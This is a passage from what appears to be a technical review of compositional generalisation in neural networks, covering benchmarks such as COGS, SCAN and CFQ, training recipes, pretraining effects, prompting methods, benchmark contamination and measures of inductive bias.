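Their remedy is to build a suitable bias into the model or to use pretrained models, which have already been trained on sentences with phrases in subjects. A pretrained T5 scored 76% on the subject-phrase test of ReCOGS, but Yao and Koller's T5 had scored 0% on the same test in COGS. Familiarity with English subjects is therefore not enough, and the differences between the benchmarks, including the format, the extra training examples and the scoring, must matter too.

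Moisio and colleagues reject the charge of unfairness. Geiger and colleagues call their property both sufficient for fairness and a "minimal requirement", but Moisio and colleagues accept only that it is sufficient. If every structure had to occur in every position during training, nobody could test structural generalisation. They argue that people generalise in this way easily, and can follow a sentence whose subject is a clause of thirty-odd words even if they have never met that structure in that position. They think the experiments with "Paula" and "beside" show only that these structural cases are harder than these lexical ones.

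The human evidence is also disputed. Kim and Smolensky designed their second experiment to rule out help from English, but Jabbar and colleagues reply that a participant who put "cracked" on the subject may simply have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. But they accept that nobody yet has a good understanding of how far people generalise in such tasks.

Separating two uses of the test resolves much of the disagreement. It is a legitimate test of inductive bias, and LeAR shows that a learner with a suitable bias can pass with the same data. But it is weak evidence about what standard networks would learn from real language, which contains the examples missing from the training data. Kim and Linzen counted 13 phrases in subjects and over 100 in objects in a collection of speech to children, and they conceded that their test may be harder than the problem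 children face.

### More kinds of noun phrase

The third reply applies the lesson of the SCAN experiments to grammar. COGS has between 20 and about 400 words in each word class but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, plain nouns, and nouns with a prepositional phrase. Moisio and colleagues tested whether having so few kinds of noun phrase explains the low scores on the subject-phrase test.

They added more kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training set but kept prepositional phrases out of subjects. The Transformers used Wu and colleagues' settings and ran with 12 random seeds. The logical forms differed slightly from the originals, and this change alone raised accuracy on the subject-phrase test from 0.0% to 2.1%. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

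| Training set | Example of what is new | Accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, enlarged | "Mary saw a cat on a mat" | 1.7% (1.7) |
| + attached verb phrases in subjects | "a dog eating a bone saw…" | 6.2% (4.3) |
| + attached verb phrases in objects | "…saw a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% (8.5) |
| + adjectives | "a big dog" | 26.0% (13.7) |
| + relative clauses | "a small mouse that walked" | 55.4% (18.2) |
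| + plurals | "big dogs" | 69.3% (12.7) |
| + verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3% (10.2) |
| + two artificial constructions | "big dogs a1 a bone" | 92.4% (1.9) |

The first row controls for dataset size. Each addition makes the training set larger, so Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original set by 60%, to match the largest variant, by swapping words in existing sentences. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 1.7%, so the gains in the later rows don't come from dataset size.

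The row for verb tenses also tests the hypothesis, which predicts little effect because tenses add variety to the sentences but not to the noun phrases. Accuracy rose by four points, less than half the standard deviation. Attached verb phrases helped more once they occurred in objects as well as subjects, even though the test concerns subjects. This again counts against the numbering explanation.

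The last step is weaker evidence than the ones before it. An artificial construction such as "the dog a2 a deck" has a noun, a linking word and another noun phrase, and its logical form connects the two nouns much as a preposition would. Moisio and colleagues gave the constructions separate labels, so this is not Wu and colleagues' shared-label shortcut. But the network has to generalise much less to get from "a2 a deck" to "on a deck" than to get there from an adjective. With natural English constructions alone, accuracy reached about 70%.

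This is well short of the near-perfect scores on some lexical cases. Moisio and colleagues point out that their largest set has only five natural kinds of noun phrase and lacks possessives ("the cat's owner"), compound nouns and many other kinds. They find it plausible that the gap between lexical and structural generalisation would be insignificant for Transformers trained on real text, but they did not test this. Their COGS result also comes from the subject-phrase test alone, because the nesting tests contain variable names that never occur in training.

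To cover more structures, Moisio and colleagues turned to SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS that focuses on structural generalisation and adds questions and relative clauses. In one of its cases, the training questions ask only about the subject or object of simple verbs ("What did Emma eat?"), and the test also asks about verbs with a recipient ("What did Emma give to the cat?"). They left out four of SLOG's test cases, three because of the unseen variable names and one because Transformers already get nearly all of it right.

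They changed the format of the logical forms and added attached verb phrases, adjectives, plurals and tenses. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, and they credit most of the increase to the greater variety of noun phrases. The gains were very uneven:

- On clauses nested in the middle of a sentence, to a shallower depth than in training, accuracy rose from near zero to around 80%.
- On prepositional phrases in subjects, it rose from near zero to about 35%.
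- On relative clauses in subjects, it rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%.

The format of the logical form also mattered in SLOG. For questions about a recipient, such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the logical form has a question mark in the recipient's place. Networks trained on formulas whose terms followed the order of the sentence wrote the question mark more than once in 63% of their answers. This fell to 18% when they were trained on equivalent formulas that introduced the jacket before assigning the roles.

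Accuracy varied widely between random seeds in most of these experiments. Moisio and colleagues used only Transformers, with a single group of settings per experiment, and they do not claim that enough type diversity would bring Transformers to human-level generalisation.

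## Changing the model: training recipe, size and pretraining

Moisio and colleagues used one group of settings per experiment, as many researchers do. But a near-zero score is evidence that a model generalises poorly only if the model was trained competently, and on several benchmarks the first experimenters had not found good settings.

In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber argued that researchers had "largely underestimated" Transformers on benchmarks such as SCAN. Unlike Patel and colleagues, who later pointed to the training data, they kept the data mostly the same and changed settings that researchers had carried over from machine translation.

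### The training recipe

The first setting is early stopping, which usually keeps a network from memorising by ending training once it stops improving on a validation set of held-back examples. In COGS, the validation sentences are of the same kinds as the training sentences, and a Transformer soon gets nearly all of them right while its accuracy on the 21 generalisation cases is still rising. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else, the Transformer's average accuracy on those cases rose from 35% to 65%.

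The 35% also depended on luck. Changing the random seed from 1 to 2 in the original code gave a Transformer that scored 2.5%.

The second setting is the scale of the embeddings. A Transformer has no built-in representation of word order, so it adds a code for each word's position to the word's embedding. If one is much larger, it obscures the other. The standard recipe multiplies the word embeddings by a constant. Csordás and colleagues shrank the position codes instead. This made little difference on COGS (80% against 78%) but more on PCFG SET, a benchmark by Hupkes and colleagues in which a model carries out operations on lists. For example, "reverse copy" followed by A B C gives C B A. On commands longer than those in training, accuracy was 65% with the new scaling and 47% with the standard one.

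The third change is to replace absolute position codes with relative ones. Absolute codes number the words from the start of the sequence, so a network can learn to stop after the 22nd action because no training answer was longer. Relative codes give the distance between two words, such as "two places to the left", which means the same thing anywhere in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues concluded that absolute codes are the main reason Transformers stop too early on long outputs.

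The table compares earlier published scores with theirs. "Shared weights" means that the network applies the same layer repeatedly, as the Universal Transformer does.

| Test | Earlier score | Standard Transformer, new recipe | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 80% | 81% (relative positions) |
| PCFG SET, longer commands | 50% | 65% | 85% (relative positions, shared weights) |
| PCFG SET, new combinations | 72% | 87% | 96% (relative positions, shared weights) |
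| SCAN, training on up to 26 actions | 0% | 30% | 100% (relative positions, shared weights) |
| CFQ, longer outputs | about 66% | 57% | 81% (relative positions, shared weights) |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 19% | 20% | 20% (all variants) |

On PCFG SET, most of the gain for the standard Transformer came from training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25.

The network with relative positions solved SCAN's length split when the training outputs ran to 26 actions. On the original split, which trains on outputs of up to 22 actions, it scored 20%, about the same as the best of Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks. The lower limit also removes some combinations from training altogether, and about 80% of the test commands contain one of them. Raising the limit to 26 restores many of these combinations and leaves mainly the problem of length. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the network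 still struggles with combinations of rules it has never seen.

The MCD splits of CFQ, which also test new combinations, support the same conclusion, since no adjustment to the training recipe changed the score by more than about a point.

Even the gain on COGS may be weak evidence of generalisation to new sentence structures. A model that solved all 18 lexical cases and failed all three structural ones would average 85.7%. The 81% is lower than that, so it could be reached without any progress on the structural cases.

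The improved scores also raise the question of how to choose settings fairly. On most of these datasets, every reasonable model gets close to 100% on the ordinary validation set, so it can't be used to tell a good recipe from a bad one. Csordás and colleagues had to look at accuracy on the generalisation test itself, which Keysers and colleagues had refused to do. Csordás and colleagues admitted that this risks fitting a model to the test, and asked for benchmarks with a separate generalisation set for tuning. Until those exist, tuning only on the validation set tends to understate what an architecture can do, while tuning on the generalisation test tends to overstate it.

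*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far extended training can improve generalisation. "Grokking" is when a network succeeds on new cases long after it has mastered its training data. The Transformers in the study learned 40,000 invented facts and answered questions that chain two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. For 5% of the facts, the training set contained no chained questions. The networks mastered their training data after about 100,000 steps, but their accuracy on chains with those facts took about a million steps to level off.

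He and colleagues then taught the networks 2,000 new facts. The networks could often use a new fact as the first link of a chain but not as the second, unless they received many more examples or another very long stretch of training. The original long training had produced the right answers on the original test, but not a rule that the networks could apply freely to new facts.

### Which design choices help, and where

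In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) worked on the same problem at the same time but varied the architecture. They trained small Transformers from scratch on twelve tasks, including addition, reversing a list, SCAN, COGS and the first MCD split of CFQ.

One of their changes was a copy decoder. An ordinary decoder assigns a probability to every symbol it could write next. The copy decoder mixes these probabilities with a second set, which it produces by attending to the input, so that it can copy words directly from there. This suits COGS, where the nouns of the sentence reappear in the logical form. The changes in the table are cumulative.

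| Model | Average of 12 tasks | SCAN jump | COGS | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, absolute positions | 13.7% | 0.3% | 17.7% | 30.4% |
| + relative positions | 34.6% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 31.1% |
| + copy decoder | 40.3% | 1.0% | 51.1% | 29.5% |
| + two more layers | 47.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% | 30.1% |
| + wider layers, shared weights | 52.7% | 0.2% | 47.5% | 32.7% |

The average almost quadrupled, mostly because of gains on the arithmetic and list tasks. Addition, for example, rose from 0.5% to about 98% with relative positions. But the score on the jump split stayed below 2% in every variant, which Ontañón and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of learning a symbol from one or very few appearances.

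Inductive biases that raise a model's average score can also lower its accuracy on some kinds of new combination. On COGS, a model with a copy decoder and shared weights scored 47.5% overall, against 27.8% for a plain baseline. It did far better on nouns in new positions, but scored 0% on turning active verbs into passive ones, where the baseline scored 60.4%.

The largest gain on COGS came from having the network tag each word instead of writing a formula. Each word got five tags, including its parent (the word it depends on) and its role, and a fixed program assembled the formula from them. The best network of this kind averaged 78.4%. On the structural tests, it scored 29.9% on phrases in subjects, 68.1% on nested phrases and 23.3% on nested clauses, where the ordinary versions had scored close to zero. This network had no decoder, which fits Yao and Koller's finding that the decoder is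 the weak half of the network.

On CFQ, a more compact output format raised accuracy from about 30% to as much as 55.5%. The original query language needs four separate statements for a question about who directed and acted in two films, and the compact format groups them into one. In both cases the designers did part of the composing themselves, so these scores are not evidence that standard Transformers can do all of it.

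Minor implementation choices also mattered. Ontañón and colleagues could not reproduce some of their own results in a different software library until they matched defaults such as the range of the random starting weights.

### Bigger networks, more tasks

Larger networks trained from scratch tend to do worse on small benchmarks. Kim and Linzen found that larger models on COGS had, if anything, lower average scores and more variable ones, and Patel and colleagues found much the same on SCAN's jump split. The most extreme comparison is in Orhan's *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021). A Transformer with about 220 million weights, trained from scratch, averaged 43.3% over seven SCAN splits and 32.3% on COGS, while one with about 3 billion weights, also trained from scratch, averaged 3.3% and 15.5%.

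The opposite result comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, on a family of artificial tasks called hyperteachers:

1. Fix M tables of numbers, called modules and written Θ₁ to Θ_M.
2. To make a task, pick up to K modules, give each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and add them up.
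3. The task is to compute Ω · ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x) for an input x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a table that all tasks share.
4. Give the network x and a description of which modules are in use, and train it on some combinations of modules.
5. Test it on the combinations left out.

Choosing three of 16 modules for each task gives 560 combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with K, so a network soon cannot memorise them all as K increases.

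Redhardt and colleagues varied the number of modules, the number per task, the share of combinations left out, and the width and depth of the network. Generalisation improved with more training tasks, and the number needed for near-perfect results grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With enough data, larger networks did consistently better. They measured generalisation by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the network's answers account for. With 16 modules and three per task, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 whether the task description was a plain list of strengths, a sentence, a scrambled code or a few worked examples.

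Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate any hyperteacher with a number of units that grows only in proportion to M, whereas memorising every combination takes exponentially many. As the family of tasks grows, the general solution therefore needs a smaller and smaller fraction of the units that memorising needs. This resembles Jiang and colleagues' explanation of why extra verbs help in SCAN. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but Redhardt and colleagues leave open under what conditions training is guaranteed to find it.

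The result depends on what the training tasks cover. Every module has to occur in training, and the modules must not divide into groups that never appear in the same task. If they do, different hyperteachers fit the same training data, so no learner can tell which one is right. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones lowered the scores noticeably, perhaps because a network can memorise the small number of tasks that contain a rare module.

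SCAN's commands are not hyperteachers, but the jump split's training data have the same kind of gap, because "jump" never occurs with any other word. By analogy, a bigger network should not help there, and Orhan's two networks both scored 0% on that split. But the condition only identifies where the data do not determine the answer. Patel and colleagues' Transformers passed with "jump" still isolated, so a learner with a suitable bias can succeed in such cases.

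Larger networks therefore seem to generalise better when the training tasks are numerous and varied, and worse when the dataset is small and fixed. A test on visual puzzles found neither effect. *COGITAO* (2025) compared Transformers with 1, 5 and 25 million weights, each trained on 100,000 examples, and the larger ones generalised no better to new combinations. Because the experiment did not vary the training data, it contradicts only the claim that size alone is enough. *-CFQ* (2020), which extends CFQ to larger training sets, reports that new combinations remain hard at every training set size but that more examples keep reducing the errors.

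### What pretraining adds

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, compared pretraining with specialised architectures. They fine-tuned every size of T5 on SCAN and CFQ and, as a control, trained the smallest T5 from scratch. T5 is a family of Transformers that Google had pretrained to fill in missing words, mostly in English web text. The CFQ column gives the average for the MCD splits.

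| Model | Jump | Around right | Length | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS (specialised) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 1.0% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| T5, 60 million weights, from scratch | 1.4% | 5.3% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| T5, 60 million weights, pretrained | 84.1% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 28.0% |
| T5-base, pretrained | 99.5% | 33.2% | 14.4% | 31.2% |
| T5, 11 billion weights, pretrained | 98.3% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 40.9% |

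Pretraining raised T5's accuracy on the jump split from 1.4% to 84.1% at the same model size, and the next size up solved the split, although nothing in T5's architecture was designed for SCAN. CGPS, which was designed for SCAN, did worse on CFQ than any of the standard networks. Pretraining also helped on CFQ, where accuracy rose with model size, and a simplified output format raised the largest model's accuracy to 42.1%.

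The exception was the length split, where pretrained models did worse than the one trained from scratch, and the largest did worst. On CFQ, too, pretraining helped only on questions of lengths that had occurred in training. Furrer and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps with compositional generalisation "but doesn't solve it".

The two Transformers trained from scratch scored 53.3% and 5.3% on the around right split, and Zhou, Jiang and Bansal's scored 19.9%. All three are standard designs, so a single published score is weak evidence of how well Transformers perform on this split.

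Furrer and colleagues suggested that pretraining mainly teaches a model which words are alike. A network pretrained on English already represents "jump" much as it represents "run" and "walk", a similarity that Patel and colleagues' networks learned from extra verbs. If Furrer and colleagues are right, pretraining should help most on tests that replace a single word, and it did.

Orhan tested whether the benefit of pretraining depends on a shared language by fine-tuning models pretrained on little or no English. On average, pretraining still improved their scores. A German-to-French translation model rose from 59.4% to 70.6% on SCAN and from 62.7% to 83.4% on COGS, and a T5 pretrained mostly on computer code did about as well as the English one. A model pretrained on protein sequences did worse than one trained from scratch. Orhan concluded that the benefit doesn't depend on a shared language,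 but that the pretraining data has to resemble the new task in some way.

The results on individual splits are less clear-cut than these averages. Of the T5 models with about 220 million weights, the English one scored 93.6% on the jump split, the multilingual one 9.7% and the one trained on code 5.2%. On the around right split, the code model scored 62.1% and the English one 38.4%. English text seems to teach a model that "jump" is a verb, and code seems to teach it something about combining operations. The German-to-French model does not fit this account neatly, since it scored 62.7% on the jump split, compared with 2.9% without pretraining.

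On COGS, pretraining does not get models past the ceiling described above. Orhan's pretrained T5 models averaged 83.3% and 84.1%, just under the 85.7% a model can score without any structural generalisation, and Yao and Koller found that T5 fails nearly all the structural cases.

Adding layers does not remove this ceiling. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, pretrained language models of three sizes, from 41 to 374 million weights, on web text. Within each size, they made deeper models narrower so that the extra layers added no weights. Deeper models generalised better, even than shallower models that predicted text equally well. But the benefit on COGS levelled off after four to six layers and came almost entirely from the lexical cases. Even the deepest of the largest models systematically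 failed on new structures.

Fine-tuning may limit the benefit of larger models. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarises a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, who compared ways of using larger pretrained models on tasks of this kind. With fine-tuning, larger models did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. When the models were only given examples in the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers), larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

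### Solving SCAN with a prompt

The most striking result on SCAN uses no training on the benchmark at all. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a large model of that time, a small number of worked examples and had it solve each command in pieces. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the procedure runs as follows:

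1. The first prompt contains eight examples of splitting a command. One of them splits "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk".
2. The model splits the new command in the same way, into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
3. The second prompt contains 14 examples of translating commands into actions, with the reasoning written out. The one for "jump left" explains that its output is the output of "turn left" followed by the output of "jump", so TURN_LEFT and then JUMP.
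4. The model translates the first piece, "look right". The researchers add its answer to the prompt and ask for "look around right", and so on through the list.

This procedure scored 99.7% on the length split and about the same on all other splits and on the whole of SCAN. Without the splitting step, the same 14 examples gave 16.2%, and without the written reasoning 16.7%. Weaker models also improved, including an older version, code-davinci-001, which went from 0.4% with plain examples to 60.7%.

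The model made only 13 mistakes on the length split. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around". In one of these, it correctly read "run around right" as a turn and a run repeated four times, but then gave nine repetitions for "thrice" instead of twelve. In the other seven, it read "after" as "and".

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* extended the method to CFQ, whose questions are harder to split. SCAN stopped being a hard test for large language models in 2022. Code-davinci-002 is now several generations old, so the 16% it scored with simpler prompts doesn't show how well current models do.

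The experiment tests a different ability from the jump split, though. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover all of SCAN's rules, and one of them is "jump left", so "jump" is no longer an isolated verb. The prompts also demonstrate how to take a command apart. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can apply rules demonstrated in its prompt to much longer commands, but not which rule it would apply if the examples fitted more than one.

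### What a pretrained model has already seen

The same problem affects fine-tuned models. Benchmarks such as COGS depend on controlling where each word appears in training, as with the single "hedgehog" sentence. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, pointed out that pretraining removes this control. A model pretrained on much of the web has seen "hedgehog" as an object many times, so its success may reflect memory of those sentences rather than an inference from the single training example.

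Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the held-out words in COGS with strings of characters that did not occur in the pretraining text or, in a second version, by giving each held-out word a new embedding. The T5 models did worse on both versions than on the original COGS. Kim and colleagues call this gap overestimation.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extends the experiment and adds models without pretraining for comparison. When the researchers replaced the words, the pretrained models' scores dropped drastically, but the other models' scores did not. If strange words were simply harder for any model, both groups' scores should have dropped.

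Whether this counts as overestimation depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how well T5 handles the word "hedgehog" has no reason to discount its pretraining. But a pretrained model cannot show whether a Transformer favours the general rule when its only evidence is one example. The T5 scores on the jump split are ambiguous in the same way. They fit Patel and colleagues' view that standard networks generalise once their training is varied enough, but the pretraining text also contained "jump" in every position where a verb can appear.

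Exposure to structures is harder to control than exposure to words. Researchers can't replace a structure, such as a phrase attached to a subject, with an invented string, and every large collection of English contains such phrases. A pretrained model's success on a structural test therefore shows what a network can do after meeting the structure, not whether it would extend a phrase from objects to subjects on its own. Failures are easier to interpret. Yao and Koller's pretrained T5 scored 0% on the subject-phrase test of COGS despite this exposure.

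The benchmark itself may also be in the pretraining text. Lake and Baroni first posted their SCAN paper in 2017, and later papers and public datasets have reprinted its commands with their answers, so any model that learned from web text after that date may have been trained on part of the test. The study *soft contamination* deals with training text that matches benchmark items in content but not in wording, and treats it as a source of both shallow generalisation and memorised answers.

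Familiar combinations can contribute a lot to an image model's score. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and several published methods raise their scores on compositional benchmarks. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested whether the improved models handle new pairings of objects and attributes or only pairings they had met in training. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers controlled the pairings, accuracy fell steadily as the share of new pairings rose.

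Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, argue that nobody can measure how new a test item is to a large model without access to the model's training data. Using only problems published after a model's training ended avoids exact copies, but doesn't show how new those problems are to the model. Voigt and colleagues therefore trained Transformers on an artificial language in which they knew every example. The task was to write a short arithmetic program, built from operations such as addition, sine and square root, that reproduces 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs.

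One study listed all programs with up to six operations and measured how similar any two were in structure and in behaviour. Networks trained on the central 80% of structures performed more than 30% worse on the outlying 20% than on new programs from the central region. More computing power helped, but multiplying it by a given factor added only about the same amount to performance each time. Networks trained on programs that varied in both structure and behaviour solved about 19% of unfamiliar problems at the first attempt, compared with about 10% for networks whose training programs varied in only one of the two.

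## Measuring inductive bias directly, and theory

A benchmark score depends on both a network's inductive bias and its training data, even when the experimenter controls every training example. Patel and colleagues learned about the bias by changing the data. Other researchers have trained networks on a few examples that fit several rules and recorded which rule each network follows. Researchers have also proved results about what certain networks can generalise to, and looked for the rule inside a trained network.

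### Description length

On the jump split, accuracy cannot separate a network that nearly learned the verb rule from one that learned nothing like it, because both score zero. Kharitonov and Chaabouni proposed a finer measure, description length. The idea goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed continuing a string in whichever way gives the whole string the shortest description. In their version, a network is biased towards a rule if it can describe the answers that follow from the rule cheaply. The calculation imagines Alice sending answers to Bob, who has the same commands and an identical copy of the network:

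1. Alice sends the training answers, and both train their copies on them.
2. For a new command, the network gives some probability p to the answer that follows from the rule. Sending that answer costs −ln p nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), so likely answers are cheap and unlikely ones expensive.
3. Both add the command and its answer to the training data, retrain from the same starting weights and move on to the next command.
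4. The description length is the total cost, L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | xₜ), where p comes from the network trained on everything before item t. The cost of the training answers is the same for every rule and can be ignored.

The experimenter computes L once for each rule, and the rule with the smaller L is the one the network favours.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on the jump split answers "jump twice" with WALK WALK (probability 0.90), JUMP JUMP (0.06) or JUMP (0.01). Its accuracy is zero by both the verb rule and the stand-alone rule, but encoding JUMP JUMP takes 2.8 nats and encoding JUMP takes 4.6. Suppose also that after learning JUMP JUMP, the network gives the verb rule's answer to "jump thrice" a probability of 0.5 (0.7 nats), while after learning JUMP, it gives the stand-alone rule's answer a probability of 0.2 (1.6 nats). The totals are 3.5 nats for the verb rule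 and 6.2 for the stand-alone rule, so this network leans towards the verb rule.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured this on the real jump split, with ten runs per architecture. Their version of the stand-alone rule maps every command containing "jump" to a single JUMP.

| Network | Accuracy (verb rule) | Description length, verb rule | Description length, stand-alone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 0% | 8,300 nats | 45,000 nats |
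| LSTM with attention | 0% | 9,100 | 34,800 |
| Transformer | 0% | 7,300 | 23,700 |
| Convolutional, narrow window | 14% | 3,500 | 19,000 |
| Convolutional, wide window | 36% | 1,800 | 24,300 |

Every architecture favoured the verb rule, even though the stand-alone rule's answers are only one action long. They concluded that a preference for memorising "jump" as a complete command does not explain why networks fail on SCAN. Jiang and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion from their Transformer's errors.

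However, the networks in this experiment received the answers in blocks of 1,024 commands. Only the first block tests a network that has seen "jump" just on its own. By the second, it has trained on a thousand longer "jump" commands, and Lake and Baroni's LSTM needed only 32 such commands to reach 88%. The description lengths therefore show mainly that networks learn the verb rule faster than the stand-alone rule once they have evidence for it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni count learning speed as part of a bias, so by their definition this result fits the view that standard networks have a weak bias in the right direction.

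A smaller task gave a different result for Transformers. It has 40 symbols, each with its own output, and the word "thrice", which triples the output of the symbol after it. The training data included every symbol alone and some of them with "thrice". When only six appeared with "thrice", every architecture favoured memorisation, that is, answering "thrice a" as if it were "a". With 36, the convolutional network strongly favoured composition (1.4 nats for composition against 49.9 for memorisation), and the LSTM with attention favoured it slightly. The Transformer still favoured memorisation (6.4 nats against 147.8 for composition).

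The Transformer's preference reversed when Kharitonov and Chaabouni lengthened its embeddings from 16 numbers to 256. Only three of 136 settings produced a reversal, so the preferences are fairly stable overall, but this one affected the preference that matters for SCAN. Preferences also depend on the training example. Trained on one example pairing forty a's with forty b's, nearly all LSTMs learned to write as many b's as there were a's in the input. Trained on ten of each, they leaned towards always writing ten b's. Transformers and convolutional networks memorised the output at every length. Claims that LSTMs "can count" or that Transformers "prefer to memorise" therefore apply to particular settings and examples.

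The method is hard to apply to large language models because it retrains the network from its starting weights after every block. Kharitonov and Chaabouni did test a network with a single stack of layers, close to the design of language models, and found the same preferences as in an ordinary Transformer. But their single-stack network was small and had no pretraining. In a pretrained model, a short description length could come from the architecture or from the training text.

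### The choice of candidate rules

Comparing two rules does not show whether a model would prefer a third. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, repeated two of these experiments with more candidate rules and got different results.

The first has four training examples. Nine a's give "a", nine b's give "b", "aaaabaaaa" gives "b" and "bbbbabbbb" gives "a". Kharitonov and Chaabouni had considered two rules:

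- The hierarchical rule treats the string as nested pairs and outputs the symbol in the middle.
- The linear rule outputs the fifth symbol.

They found that 69% of their Transformers followed the hierarchical rule on every test string, and took this as a bias towards hierarchical structure, which matters for learning grammar. Wilson and Frank noticed that a counting rule, "output the rarer symbol", also fits this result. The original test strings, such as "aabaa", always had the odd symbol in the middle, so both rules gave the same answer. On "abaaa", the hierarchical rule gives "a" and the counting rule gives "b". With such strings in the test, 79 of 100 Transformers followed the counting rule throughout and none followed the hierarchical one.

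Wilson and Frank then made the training data more like language by varying the length of the strings, making short strings more common than long ones, and adding brackets that marked the nesting. LSTMs moved towards the hierarchical rule when short strings were more common, but Transformers kept leaning towards counting, though this may not hold for longer training. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* cites a 2023 study by Murty and colleagues in which Transformers generalised hierarchically after enough training.

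The second experiment was the "thrice" task. Kharitonov and Chaabouni had tested on whichever symbols were not used in training, so the test shrank from 34 items to 4 as the number of training examples grew, which made it easier for a network to follow one rule perfectly. Wilson and Frank used 100 symbols and kept the test items the same. They also sorted the answers into 22 patterns instead of two. Of the networks they trained, only three convolutional ones followed a single pattern throughout, and only one of those had learned "thrice". With 24 or more examples, Transformers often wrote three copies of the wrong symbol. Jiang and colleagues had seen the same kind of error on SCAN.

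Finally, Wilson and Frank compared two splits of SCAN. On the jump split, only the convolutional networks generalised at all, and not well. On a new split, "jump" appears in longer training commands with every modifier except "twice" and "thrice". LSTMs, convolutional networks and Transformers all got most of its test commands right. They did worse on commands where "jump" came directly before "twice" or "thrice" than on more complex commands with other words in between. Wilson and Frank suspect that the networks were sensitive to pairs of neighbouring words, since "jump twice" never occurs in training.

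They conclude that networks combine a verb with a new modifier only if the verb has occurred with other modifiers. That holds when there are only three example verbs, as in SCAN, but not as a general rule, because Patel and colleagues' Transformers succeeded with "jump" isolated when there were a hundred. A network can learn that a word is a verb by seeing it with other modifiers, and it can apparently also learn this from having many similar verbs in the data.

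No list of candidates is complete. *Empirical Analysis of the Inductive Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) kept the tiny training sets but analysed the frequencies in the networks' output instead of using candidates. Wilson and Frank acknowledge that tiny training sets also contain accidental regularities, which a network may learn and the experimenter may not have noticed.

### Data requirements and simplicity

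If a network with a weak bias needs more data, the amount it needs measures its bias. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare architectures. One task was to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by m. With m = 5, the list 2 1 0 3 4 adds up to 10, so the answer is 0. The study, which included more than 200,000 training runs, searched for the smallest training set from which each architecture could learn the task.

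The answer depended on how the training examples were laid out:

- When the examples gave only the final answer, six-layer Transformers failed on all but the easiest versions. LSTMs and another type of recurrent network, each with a single recurrent layer, learned the task with orders of magnitude fewer examples.
- When the examples listed the running totals after the numbers, Transformers did well. For m = 5 and lists of up to 20 numbers, they needed about 1,700 examples.
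- When the network had to write each running total as it read the matching number, Transformers needed about two million examples. Recurrent networks did best with this layout.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that Transformers learn a separate solution for each list length, so training on one length hardly helps with another and sometimes hurts. Recurrent networks reuse one solution because they update their memory in the same way at every step. Networks that shared more of their solution across lengths did better on lists longer than any in training. Recurrent networks lost this advantage when they had to write the running totals after reading the whole list. The encoder-decoder LSTMs in SCAN experiments also read the whole command before they write, which may partly explain why they fail the length split.

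Another approach tests whether networks favour simple rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained Transformers on sequences from two kinds of random process. In one, the next symbol depends only on the last symbol, and in the other it depends on the last three. The more complex kind can imitate the simpler one, so a sequence from the simple process fits both. The Transformers still chose the simpler explanation for such sequences. Larger Transformers learned to do this faster, while LSTMs needed to be much larger to do it reliably. Because the network makes this choice while reading its prompt, without any retraining, this design is easier to adapt to language models than measuring description length.

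What counts as simple depends on the network, though. *ALTA* (2024) introduces a tool for writing programs that a Transformer can execute, and compares two programs for the same task. It reports that a step-by-step program needed 7 rules and a program that sums everything first needed 31. The trained Transformers behaved more like the one with 31, which needs fewer layers. The results on SCAN were similar. A rule that is short to write down, such as SCAN's rule for "twice", may therefore not be simple for a Transformer.

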